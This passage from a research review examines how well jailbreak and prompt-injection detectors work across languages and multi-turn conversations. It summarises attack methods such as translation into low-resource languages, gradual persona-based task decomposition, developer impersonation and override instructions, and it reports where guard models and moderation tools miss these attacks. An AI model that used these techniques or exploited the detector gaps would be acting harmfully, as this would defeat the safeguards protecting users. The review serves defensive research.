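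Translation errors can also make the gap between English and other languages look too large. An English speaker might ask a model to "spill the beans" about the secret word. A literal Italian translation would be about legumes but would still be labeled "attack", so a detector that correctly found nothing wrong would lose a point. CultureGuard checks its training data by translating it back into English. This removes some of these errors, but it also discards slang that the translator handles badly, so the detector gets less practice with the expressions it most needs to learn.

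Bansal and Mishra point to translation as one reason for CREST's weak result on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a naturally collected dataset about cultural harms. The larger CREST model had an F1 of 56.8%, and PolyGuard had 75.7%. Translation can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller CREST model had the same kind of training and scored 69.4%.

Mixing languages and changing scripts are separate difficulties. On a test of harmful prompts that switch between languages, the larger CREST model scored 92.5%, PolyGuard 90.6% and Llama Guard 3 76.9%. But PolyGuard performed close to chance when Hindi was written in Latin letters. The message "marmalade ka secret word batao" combines both difficulties, because it mixes English with romanised Hindi. A test in standard Hindi, written in Devanagari, would not show how a detector handles such messages.

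Tests written by native speakers also have problems. In the French hate-speech data, individual annotators labelled as hateful 55% of the cases that were officially harmless. Partly because of this disagreement, three guard models appeared to perform as well as people in French. The same could happen with harms that depend on religion or social rank, where communities may disagree about whether a phrase is an insult or an ordinary description.

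F1 scores can also leave out false alarms. Every prompt in MultiJail is harmful, so no detector can raise a false alarm on it. The larger CREST model's F1 of 93.3% there means only that it caught about 87% of the prompts. A single threshold may also produce very different results across languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier whose typical score for harmless cases was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore flag a typical harmless message in Portuguese but not in French.

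Small tests exaggerate the differences between languages and can show a gap even when the detector works equally well in all of them. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a detector has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and is tested on 100 cases per language, the best and worst languages will differ by an average of 9.2 percentage points through chance alone. With 800 cases per language, the expected difference is still 3.3 points.

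### Would technique labels transfer better?

Sabadin and colleagues hypothesize, but do not test, that what a message does is more stable across languages than the words it uses. Their examples include asking a child to keep a conversation secret, demanding payment and isolating someone from friends. If they are right, many technique labels should transfer well too. For example, a false claim to be the developer has the same purpose in Italian, Zulu and English. A detector would still have to understand the language to recognize the behaviour.

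Some techniques are closely tied to a language or script. The Sapienza taxonomy includes writing in capital letters, which Arabic and Chinese don't have. Misspellings and unusual alphabets also work differently from one script to another. Harm labels differ in how much local knowledge they require. Recognizing an insult about caste requires it, while instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous everywhere. How well detection transfers from English may therefore depend more on the particular label than on whether it names a technique or a harm.

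None of the multilingual tests described here measures how well technique labels transfer. Even the tests made of jailbreaks check only whether the detector can tell that a text is unsafe or identify the kind of harm it contains. The nearest evidence is IndicGuard's performance in the six languages missing from its training. Its F1 on prompts was lower there than in the ten trained languages, by 9.0 points for general harm, 7.3 for cultural harm and 7.1 for jailbreaks. Jailbreak detection lost the fewest points, but it declined more than general-harm detection in relative terms, because its shortfall from a perfect score nearly doubled while the shortfall for general harm grew by about two-thirds.

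The technique list raised GPT-5's recall on attacks from the mostly Italian Sapienza dataset, but there was no matching set of English attacks for comparison, so this result doesn't answer the question either.

For a direct test, native speakers would write attacks in several languages with the same combinations of technique and harm, along with harmless conversations that look similar. One detector would assign both technique and harm labels, with its thresholds set to give the same false-positive rate in every language. Researchers could then see which kind of label loses more recall outside English. Following Sabadin and colleagues' calculations, they would need about 200 cases for each label in each language to detect a rise in errors from 10% to 20%. Seven technique families in three languages would therefore require 4,200 labelled examples, although one conversation could supply several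 of them.

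## Attacks that are both multi-turn and not in English

An attacker can spread a request over several turns, write it in a language that safety training barely covered, or do both. How often the combination succeeds depends on how the two weaknesses interact. Suppose a model answers 5% of forbidden requests when users ask plainly in English, 10% when they ask plainly in Zulu, and 40% when they build up to the request in English (these numbers are invented). If the effects add, building up to the request in Zulu will work 45% of the time, because Zulu adds 5 percentage points. If they multiply, it will work 80% of the time, because Zulu doubles the rate. If they overlap, the rate will stay near 40%.

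Translation and gradual conversation plausibly overlap in their effect on the main model. Both can keep it from recognizing a request it should refuse, so translation may add less when each message already looks harmless. The combination could be worse for a detector. A guard model that handles Zulu poorly and checks one turn at a time could miss the attack because of the language or because no single message looks harmful.

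### Translating the human jailbreaks

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tested multi-turn attacks in languages other than English on chatbots. They used Google Translate to translate the MHJ conversations, which people had written in English, into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. To find the good translations, they translated each text back into English and measured its similarity to the original in three ways. They kept only texts that scored at least one standard deviation above the average for their language on all three measures, which left 55 of the 537 conversations. The same filter left 47 single prompts from MultiJail.

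They then sent the user messages one after another to seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, and labelled the replies by hand, relying on English translations. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

Single prompts rarely drew harmful replies. Only DeepSeek's rate exceeded 10% in any language, reaching 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the overall effect of language was not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

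Marx and Dunaiski contrast these results with the 83.49% rate that Deng and colleagues found for Swahili on GPT-3.5 in 2023, and conclude that translation alone has become much less effective. This comparison probably overstates the improvement in newer models, because Deng's team got rates that high only after adding a jailbreak instruction to each prompt, whereas Marx and Dunaiski sent the prompts without one.

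The multi-turn attacks succeeded far more often. In English, the rate of harmful replies ranged from 52.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% on GPT-4o mini. The table gives the averages by language and the results of a second experiment in which people conducted the conversations themselves.

| Language | Translated scripts, seven models | Human testers, three models | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
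| English (original scripts) | 72.7% | 88.1% | 15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 |

With the scripts, language had a clear effect, but the opposite of the one the theory of mismatched generalization predicts. On average, attacks worked less often in each of the four African languages than in English. Claude 3.5 Haiku was an exception in Afrikaans, where attacks succeeded in 60.0% of the 55 conversations, but that is only four more than in English.

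Marx and Dunaiski suspect that bad translations destroyed the meaning of the prompts in Zulu and Xhosa, so the lower rates there don't show that the models were safer. They found more irrelevant and nonsensical replies in those two languages and report a correlation of up to 0.92 between translation quality and attack success. A correlation that high was probably calculated from each language's average, and with only four languages it could arise by chance about 8% of the time.

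English also had a head start, because the MHJ dataset contains only conversations that had already worked in English, although against a different model.

In the second experiment, native speakers corrected the first translated message and then continued the conversation for up to ten messages, adapting to the replies. Marx and Dunaiski take the higher success rates in Zulu and Xhosa as confirmation that poor translation had held the scripts back. But the rate rose by even more in English, where there was no translation to correct. The testers could change course after a refusal, which a script cannot do. They also attacked only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok, so their average left out Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant model. Either difference could explain much of the increase. (The paper's conclusion gives larger gains of 28.6% and 30.6% for Xhosa and Zulu, which don't match its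 own results.)

The tester's skill also mattered a great deal. Success rates for the three Zulu speakers ranged from 29.2% to 78.8%, a wider gap than between any two languages in the table. Only one person tested Swahili, so its small increase may reflect the tester more than the language.

Afrikaans is the best comparison because it had the best machine translations and three testers with similar results. Their average result was almost the same as in English. This fits the idea that the two techniques overlap, since writing in Afrikaans made little difference to an attacker who could already hold a persuasive conversation.

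### An agent attacked in seven languages

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models working as agents, able to use tools such as web search to carry out tasks. It used 44 harmful tasks from AgentHarm, an existing benchmark, each in four wordings. Its automated attacker, STING, divides a task into steps that fit a harmless-looking persona and pursues them over several turns. One judge checks whether the agent has refused, and another checks whether it has completed the current step. The attack succeeds only if the agent completes every step.

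STING tried up to ten plans for each request, with up to ten turns per plan. It wrote the plans in English and the messages in one of seven languages. The table shows the share of the 176 requests on which it succeeded.

| Main model | English | Lowest of the other six | Highest of the other six | At least one of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 85.2% | 80.1% (Telugu) | 89.2% (French) | 98.9% |
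| GPT-5.1 | 44.3% | 46.6% (Chinese and Urdu) | 52.8% (Hindi) | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.7% | 60.2% (Chinese) | 68.8% (Urdu) | 81.8% |

Talokar and colleagues conclude that attacks do not consistently succeed more often in languages with less training text. Of the seven languages tested, Urdu and Telugu have the least training text, yet Telugu was the hardest language for the attacker on Qwen3-Next. On both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, attacks succeeded least often in English, and the other languages averaged about five percentage points higher on each model. Those two models seem slightly weaker outside English, but not increasingly so as training text becomes scarcer.

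A success rate is the same whether attacks worked on the first plan or the tenth. To account for speed, Talokar and colleagues also calculated hazard ratios, which medical researchers use to compare how soon patients fall ill. The hazard here is the chance that the next plan works, given that all the earlier ones have failed. The ratio divides that chance in another language by the chance in English for the same harmful task. If a plan in English has a 10% chance and the hazard ratio for Urdu is 1.5, a plan in Urdu has roughly a 15% chance. A ratio below 1 means the attacker does worse in that language than in English.

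On Gemini 3 Flash, the 95% intervals were entirely above 1 for French (1.04 to 1.64), Ukrainian (1.11 to 1.79) and Urdu (1.18 to 2.08). On Qwen3-Next, they were entirely below 1 for Hindi (0.62 to 0.98) and Telugu (0.44 to 0.74). Every interval for GPT-5.1 included 1. Five of the 18 comparisons differed clearly from English, while chance alone would produce about one. Language seems to matter, but the direction of its effect depends on the model.

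In Telugu, Qwen3-Next often chose the right tools for the harmful task but used them imperfectly, so the output didn't complete the step. A separate score for how much of the harmful task the agent carried out was slightly higher in Telugu than in English (74.1 and 72.6 out of 100). As with Zulu, the attack failed partly because the model was less competent, and a more capable model might complete the task.

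Judging errors in Telugu could hide a real difference between languages, so people checked a sample of verdicts from all seven languages. The refusal judge had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.93 on 570 samples, and the step-completion judge had 0.99 and 0.94 on 260. These figures make a large overall error unlikely. But 260 samples is only about 37 per language, and the pooled figures could hide poor accuracy in one language.

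GPT-5.1's rate rises from 44.3% in English to 77.3% in the last column of the table, where success in any language counts. Both the switch of languages and the extra attempts could contribute to this increase, because an attacker who tries seven languages also gets up to 70 plans instead of ten. Without a test of 70 plans in English, we can't tell how much each contributes.

### Why the findings differ

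Tests from 2023 found large increases in attack success in low-resource languages, STING found small and inconsistent ones, and the translated MHJ scripts succeeded less often than the originals. These findings can be reconciled.

The results depend partly on how well the main model knows the language. On harmless AgentHarm tasks, the three models scored between 69.6 and 79.1 out of 100 in the six other languages, compared with 76.0 to 79.2 in English, so they could evidently follow instructions in all seven. Xhosa makes up only 0.0007% of Common Crawl, and the models in the Xhosa experiment often replied with nonsense. Better multilingual safety training may also have closed some of the gap between languages since 2023.

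The attackers also differed. STING writes each message in the target language and rewords it after a refusal or a confused reply, so a bad sentence wastes only one turn. In a fixed script, a bad sentence stays in the conversation, and later messages may depend on it. Writing STING's plans in French, Hindi or Telugu instead of English changed the harmful-task score by at most 2.2 points, so the English plans don't explain the weak effect of language.

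A high success rate in English also leaves little room for another language to increase it. That could explain why switching languages made little difference for Qwen3-Next, where the English rate was 85.2%, but not for GPT-5.1, which resisted more than half of the requests in English and was only slightly weaker in other languages.

For main models, the evidence favours overlap between the effects of using several turns and using another language, with a small added effect on some models. This evidence is far from conclusive. To tell whether the effects add or overlap, researchers need to test single-turn and multi-turn attacks both in English and in another language, with the same number of attempts for each of the four combinations. STING compared single prompts, tried once, with up to ten multi-turn plans, and the MHJ experiment used different requests for its single-turn and multi-turn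 tests.

### Detectors against the combination

Marx and Dunaiski did not test a detector. The Sapienza test of GPT-5 used mostly Italian, multi-turn attacks, but it had no matching English attacks for comparison.

Talokar and colleagues offer a more direct comparison. They tested two detectors with Qwen3-Next by rerunning STING in all seven languages with up to five plans. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta that looks for jailbreaks and injected instructions, checked each user message. OpenAI's moderation tool filtered both the attacker's messages and the agent's replies. A third test used no detector, only an added safety instruction in the agent's prompt to refuse when the conversation as a whole revealed a harmful plan.

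The table shows how far each defence reduced the harmful-task score, relative to no defence.

| Language | Llama Prompt Guard 2 | OpenAI moderation | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.8% | 12.5% | 38.9% |
| Chinese | 2.4% | 12.0% | 38.2% |
| French | 0.3% | 17.2% | 34.8% |
| Ukrainian | 0.4% | 10.8% | 33.3% |
| Hindi | 0.8% | 7.7% | 40.5% |
| Urdu | 0.1% | 7.1% | 38.9% |
| Telugu | 0% | 2.4% | 36.7% |

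Prompt Guard detected almost no multi-turn attacks even in English, so switching to another language could not reduce its detection much. It was better at recognizing attacks in general, with a recall of 77% on the public collection of attack prompts in *AprielGuard*, most of them standalone. Its good score on single English prompts did not predict how well it would detect attacks in a conversation.

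OpenAI's tool provided some protection in English and about a fifth as much in Telugu. This would be expected if multi-turn attacks and non-English text compound each other's effect on a detector. Spreading the request over several turns hides the intent of the attacker's messages, so the tool has to find harm in replies written in a language it may read poorly. However, the tool worked better in French than in English, so the pattern does not hold for every language.

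These percentages don't measure recall, and the detectors may have caught more than the table suggests. The researchers kept the agent's highest score over all the plans they tried, so a detector had to interfere with every plan to reduce the score much. A detector that independently stopped half of the plans would still let at least one of five through 97% of the time. The false-alarm test was easier than the attack test because it used single harmless requests. Prompt Guard flagged two of these in English, and OpenAI's tool barely affected the results.

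The safety instruction worked about equally well in every language, but it lowered performance on harmless tasks by 5.8%. Qwen3-Next could evidently often recognize a harmful plan in Telugu once told to look for one. This fits Wei and colleagues' argument that a safeguard needs to be about as capable as the model it protects. A guard model with the same knowledge of Telugu and access to the whole conversation might do as well, but Talokar and colleagues did not test one. They considered Llama Guard, which can read a conversation, and dropped it after it rejected 47.2% of the harmless requests.

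### AprielGuard's translated tests

AprielGuard, which the software company ServiceNow released in December 2025, looks better suited to multi-turn attacks that are not in English. It classifies harm and attacks separately. For a conversation that ends with the main model's reply, it checks whether that reply is harmful and whether the last user message is an attack. About 160,000 of its 328,000 training examples are conversations.

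Because the model gives two verdicts, it can label the marmalade attack safe but adversarial. The paper gives that label to a similar case, an order to ignore everything above and say hello. However, the instructions for writing some of the training explanations describe manipulative requests with a harmless aim as non-adversarial, so an operator would have to test which rule the model learned.

AprielGuard's instructions list attack techniques, including gradual chains of prompts and the use of uncommon languages. It reports only whether a message is adversarial, not which technique it found. The mention of uncommon languages could lead it to flag harmless messages written in them.

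In English, AprielGuard had a recall of 92% on the attack collection and a false-positive rate of 11%. To test other languages, its developers machine-translated the harm and attack collections into French, Canadian French, German, Japanese, Dutch, Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Italian. They report F1 scores close to the English ones in all except Japanese, where performance dropped slightly. All eight are widely written, and only French was also among STING's languages.

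The translated tests seem to contain few multi-turn attacks. In the attack collection, 14,164 items are standalone prompts. The other 3,909 count as conversations, but they come from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which consist mainly of single prompts with replies. Conversations make up a larger share of the harm collection, about 79%, but most of those are also one question and one answer.

The AprielGuard paper also reports a separate test on 282 long texts, some of them multi-turn dialogues, with malicious passages inserted at different points. The model caught 98% of the attacks, again with a false-positive rate of 11%. Finding a hostile passage in a long text is a different task from noticing that a series of innocent questions has a forbidden goal. The paper also doesn't describe a translated version of this test, so its results cover other languages and long conversations only separately.

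### Which datasets cover both

Progress on detecting these attacks depends partly on data. Giarrusso and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their dataset is the first to be both multi-turn and annotated specifically for jailbreak detection. Their own review of earlier work contradicts this, since it lists MHJ (2024) and SafeDialBench (early 2025) as public multi-turn datasets with technique labels.

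Neither of those datasets is in Italian, and the researchers found no other dataset that combined Italian, multi-turn conversations and technique labels. The Sapienza dataset also allows several labels per conversation, while MHJ gives only the dominant tactic. It also includes 1,179 failed attempts, which MHJ omits. A live detector has to recognize failed attempts too, preferably before the attacker succeeds.

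None of the three datasets lets a researcher compare the same labelled attack across several languages. STING comes closest because its attacks share a plan across seven languages, but they have no technique labels.

| Dataset or detector test | Several turns | Languages | Technique labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | No | English and nine others | None, only harm categories |
| MHJ | Yes | English | One of seven tactics |
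| SafeDialBench | Yes | Italian not included | Seven techniques |
| Sapienza dataset | Yes, about three prompts on average | Mostly Italian, some English | Several per conversation, from about 50 |
| Translated MHJ scripts | Yes | English and four African languages | None reported, only harm categories |
| STING attacks | Yes, up to ten turns | English and six others | None |
| GPT-5 on the Sapienza attacks | Yes | Mostly Italian | Yes, but it found only 26% of the families |
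| Llama Prompt Guard 2 against STING | Yes, but it checked each message separately | English and six others | None, only a verdict on attacks |
| OpenAI moderation against STING | Yes | English and six others | None, only harm categories |
| AprielGuard on translated tests | Mostly single prompts or exchanges | English and eight translations | None, only a verdict on attacks |

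## Can a fixed taxonomy catch new techniques?

A technique taxonomy describes attacks that people have already seen, so critics expect a detector built on one to miss new techniques. *Steering Beyond the Support* makes the same objection to defences that adjust a model's internal activity, which fail on attacks outside the fixed set they were trained on.

The usual argument for a fixed taxonomy is that new attacks mostly recombine old mechanisms. If a list of known prompts includes a jailbreak framed as a story about a cook, it won't catch the same story once the user replaces her with a lighthouse keeper. The label "fictional framing" still applies, even if the user writes the new story in misspelt Italian. A list of mechanisms should therefore go out of date more slowly than a list of prompts. But a detector may still miss a new attack that fits an existing label.

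### Attacks as combinations of parts

Damianakis and Psounis (2026) take recombination furthest in *PIAtlas*. Their taxonomy covers prompt injection, which they define as text that overrides the instructions of an application or its user. This includes the marmalade game, where the user tries to override the developer's rule. They keep the attacker's request fixed and identify six other parts of the text that the attacker could change to make the model comply. Each part becomes a class. The examples below all ask for the secret word.

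| Part the attacker changes | Example in the marmalade game |
|---|---|
| The instruction itself | Tells the model to drop its earlier rule |
| The apparent source | Formats the message to look like part of the system prompt |
| How readable the text is | Misspells or encodes the request |
| The reason to comply | Claims to be the developer |
| The situation | Sets the request in a story about a cook |
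| The form of the reply | Demands a one-word answer |

The six classes divide into 34 techniques, and one attack can have several labels. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks. The typical template combined two classes and three techniques. The set contained 631 different combinations of techniques, so a short list of techniques can evidently describe many attacks.

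This doesn't show that the list will describe future attacks, because its designers already knew these attacks. The share of attacks that use each technique can also change. After correction for labelling errors, obfuscation appeared in about 63% of a sample of entries to a contest against a defended email assistant, compared with 5% of the benchmark templates.

Damianakis and Psounis also tried to fit 44 earlier schemes into theirs. Of the 1,488 categories in those schemes, 779 matched at least one of the six classes. The other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal, how the text reached the model or how someone found the attack.

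The Sapienza taxonomy does not map neatly onto Damianakis and Psounis's scheme. Its encoding family falls mostly into one class, but its privilege escalation family splits across three. Claiming to be an administrator gives a reason to comply, invoking a special mode sets up a situation, and using capital letters changes the instruction itself. Incremental poisoning falls partly outside the scheme, because Damianakis and Psounis label a conversation turn by turn and treat its structure as part of the delivery. Their labels would therefore not record the link between the question about toast and the earlier request for a secret.

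None of the 1,488 categories required a seventh class, which Damianakis and Psounis present as evidence, though not proof, that six are enough. This evidence is fairly weak, because the scheme's rules left few categories that could have required a new class. Any attack that fits no other class counts as a plain instruction, and any category that doesn't describe how the text is built counts as outside the scheme.

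### Ten months of changing attacks

*JailbreaksOverTime* tests how quickly a detector goes out of date. The researchers collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They drew 3,000 of the jailbreaks from 76 reusable templates that people had shared and voted on on a website. How likely they were to pick a template for a given day depended on its popularity or how fast it was gaining votes. They then fine-tuned a small language model on the first month of data and tested it on the rest.

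With the false-positive rate fixed at 0.1%, the share of attacks the detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. The researchers then retrained it every week on its own verdicts, treating each as correct. The retrained detector caught 99.7% of attacks over the test period, compared with 95.8% for the detector without retraining. Retraining every week on human labels did no better than retraining on the detector's own.

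This supports the view that attacks change gradually, but the dataset may make change look slower than it is. Each of the 76 templates supplies about 39 of the sampled jailbreaks on average, so many later attacks probably repeat templates from the training month with a different harmful request. The test therefore measures changes in the popularity of existing templates as well as the invention of new ones. It also leaves out multi-turn attacks and attacks written for a single purpose.

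The regularly retrained detector did much worse on attacks unlike any in the data. The researchers tested it on AutoDAN and GCG, two kinds of attack that computer programs generate. It caught 10% of the AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the GCG prompts that obtained a harmful reply.

Taxonomies already covered GCG attacks. The Sapienza scheme has a separate label for trigger phrases found by computer search, and PIAtlas has a technique for meaningless strings. The detector failed because it had no GCG examples to learn from. A detector that reads descriptions of techniques might do better, but this experiment didn't include one.

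### Holding a technique out of training

Researchers can simulate the arrival of a new technique by removing a known one from the training data and testing the detector on it. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) explains that a random split puts every type of attack in both the training and test data, so the score measures only how well the detector fits that collection. Holding out a whole family of attacks measures how well it detects an unfamiliar one.

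Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, used this method to test whether different jailbreaks work the same way inside a model. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and sent the resulting prompts to five open-weight models. They report 10,800 attempts, 300 more than 35 × 300, so the total may include the unmodified requests. An automated judge decided which attempts had succeeded.

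For each model, they trained probes to predict whether an attack would succeed from the internal activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Some probes used a weighted sum and others used small neural networks. Half of the examples were successful attacks, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When training and testing covered the same attack methods, the best probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% on the other two.

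Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and held out one at a time. Average accuracy on the held-out method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The probes transferred better only on a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt, which is evidence against a single internal sign of jailbreaking.

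Their result also raises a problem for recombination. The most successful attack on each of the five models was one of four methods, all of which dictate how the reply must begin, according to the PIAtlas mapping. If these four were among the ten methods tested, as seems likely, the probes usually had related attacks to learn from and still transferred poorly. Two attacks can therefore share a technique in the taxonomy but have different representations inside the model.

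However, every prompt in the data carried a harmful request, and these probes had to predict whether the model would comply. A jailbreak detector only has to recognize an attempt, which may be easier than predicting compliance when the method is unfamiliar.

Detectors do much better in some held-out tests. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to extract a system prompt. The researchers trained it on three families of attack and tested it on a fourth, holding out each family in turn.

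| Test | What was missing from training | Result on the missing attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGuard | One of four families of system-prompt extraction | 99.98% recall, no false alarms |
| Kirch and colleagues | One of ten jailbreak methods | Usually under 70% accuracy at predicting success |
| *JailbreaksOverTime*, retrained detector | AutoDAN and GCG | 10% and 14% recall on successful attacks |

The three tests measure different things, but they show that held-out results depend heavily on how researchers define a family. AdvGuard's four families all have the same goal, so the three that remain in training may closely resemble the missing one. AutoDAN and GCG did not closely resemble anything in the data, which consisted of jailbreaks written by people. A held-out test reveals little about new techniques unless researchers remove from training every attack that relies on the same mechanism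 as the held-out one.

The harmless prompts have to change too. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) moved detectors between four datasets. On average, a trained classifier flagged 47% of harmless prompts after the move. The paper's own method flagged 33% but missed more attacks, 26% compared with 17%. A detector that flagged this many harmless prompts would be unusable on live traffic, even if it recognized every new technique.

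Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the Sapienza list without removing any families. Researchers could use the same set-up to delete one family and check whether GPT-5 still flags conversations that used only that family. If it did, it would be recognizing them from the rest of the list or from its own knowledge. Damianakis and Psounis leave testing detectors class by class to future work.

### Whether people can apply the labels

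A technique label is useful for tracking new attacks only if different people apply it in the same way. Otherwise a rise in one technique may just mean that a new annotator has joined. Simple percentages exaggerate agreement when a label is very common, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

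Damianakis and Psounis checked their model's labels against those Damianakis assigned to 300 templates without seeing the model's answers. On the label for changes to the instruction itself, the model and Damianakis agreed for 299 templates. Because the model used that label 293 times and Damianakis 294 times, chance alone would produce agreement on about 96%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is still high at 0.92. Across all six classes, it ranged from 0.90 to 0.97.

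Agreement was lower at the finer level, where the model and Damianakis chose exactly the same set of techniques for only 56% of the templates. When they differed, it was usually because one of them had added or left out a technique. Still, the model found 94% of the techniques that Damianakis had marked, far more than GPT-5 found with the Sapienza list. The two tasks were very different, but PIAtlas's detailed rules for borderline cases may also have helped.

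These figures show that a model can follow the definitions as one of their creators understands them. They don't show that two other people would agree on the labels, because no second person labelled the templates. Giarrusso and colleagues report no agreement figure for the Sapienza labels. MLCommons partly avoids the problem, since its testers choose a technique before they write the attack. The survey of multi-turn jailbreaks by Li and colleagues reports agreement between two people, but they were sorting published methods, not conversations.

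Another test is to count the attacks that fit no label. A low count means little if the designers adjusted the categories to fit the same attacks, as the Sapienza researchers did and as MLCommons planned to do. The "no technique" label in the Sapienza data doesn't identify such attacks either, because it marks direct requests. A better test would freeze the taxonomy on a set date and count the attacks published afterwards that fit no label. Researchers could then compare the count from year to year, if the taxonomy had no default class for attacks that fit nowhere else.

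### Making room for unknown attacks

The easiest remedy is to add an "other" label for conversations that look like attacks but match no known technique. The label works better for sending conversations to human reviewers than as a training category, because the attacks under it may have nothing in common. But if a detector gave the label to 1% of a million harmless conversations, reviewers would have 10,000 to read, which would take more than 330 hours at two minutes each.

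A service can also run an anomaly detector beside the taxonomy to look for inputs unlike anything it knows. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, describe one called Persist-3. It compares the main model's internal activity on each prompt with its activity on each known type of attack. The result is a value *p<sub>k</sub>*, roughly the share of known attacks of type *k* that are at least as unusual for that type as the new prompt. The detector then calculates

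$$C_t = \min_k \frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=t-9}^{t} -\ln p_k(x_r),$$

where *x<sub>r</sub>* is the prompt at position *r* in the stream and *t* is the latest position. The formula averages the evidence against each known type over the last ten prompts and keeps the lowest average, so the score is high only if no known type explains the prompts. For a familiar attack, the average for the matching type should be around 1. If *p<sub>k</sub>* were 0.05 for every prompt and every type, the score would be about 3. Persist-3 raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

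Persist-3 detected 46% of unfamiliar attack types, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 65%. Adding either one to an existing detector raised the share of attacks caught, among those that would have succeeded, by 7 to 10 percentage points. But the method needs access to the main model's internals and a run of about a dozen prompts, so it would miss an attacker who succeeds early. It also assumes that the prompts are attacks, so another detector would first have to separate out harmless prompts, which don't resemble known attacks either.

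Detectors for unknown attacks can look very accurate when researchers report only AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless inputs. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested a detector, trained without examples of specific attacks, on models that read images as well as text. Its average AUC was between 0.97 and 0.98 on three models. That is a strong result, but it doesn't show how many false alarms the detector would raise at the threshold an operator would use.

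*JailbreaksOverTime* describes a different approach, which looks for prompts that work as jailbreaks, however they are written. The system starts with any prompt that drew a harmful reply. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it, and the system replaces the request with ten other harmful ones. If the new replies contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system labels the surrounding text a jailbreak. In the marmalade game, the equivalent would be checking whether the story about the cook could also extract other secret words.

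The method caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the successful GCG attacks, far more than the retrained detector did. In effect, it uses a detector of harmful content to discover new techniques. Its false-positive rate was 1%, so the researchers suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for analysts, who could add examples to the main detector's training data. The check begins only after the model has produced something harmful, and it requires ten extra replies for each suspicious prompt. It also works only for jailbreaks that can be used with many different requests, so it would probably miss a long conversation built around one goal.

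The last remedy is regular revision. Automatic retraining takes little effort, but it needs enough human labels at the start. When the researchers began with one week of human labels instead of a month and retrained monthly, recall was 95.6% at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, almost the same as without retraining. Retraining on the detector's own classifications can also reinforce its mistakes. For example, it would have added most of the AutoDAN and GCG attacks to the training data as harmless prompts.

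Revising the taxonomy takes people's time. Old conversations may already contain a new technique, so annotators have to reread them or accept that counts from before and after the change aren't comparable. Damianakis and Psounis limit revisions by adding a class only if it works through a part of the text that no existing class covers, can't be treated as a technique within an existing class, has appeared in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and calls for a different defence. These rules keep the taxonomy stable, but a new kind of attack must appear in public several times before it gets its own class.

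If the detector's prompt contains the list of techniques, as GPT-5's did in the Sapienza test, an operator can add a provisional description of a new technique the day someone reports it, without waiting for a new class in the taxonomy. The operator should then measure false alarms again on real, harmless conversations, because each added description may make the detector flag more of them.
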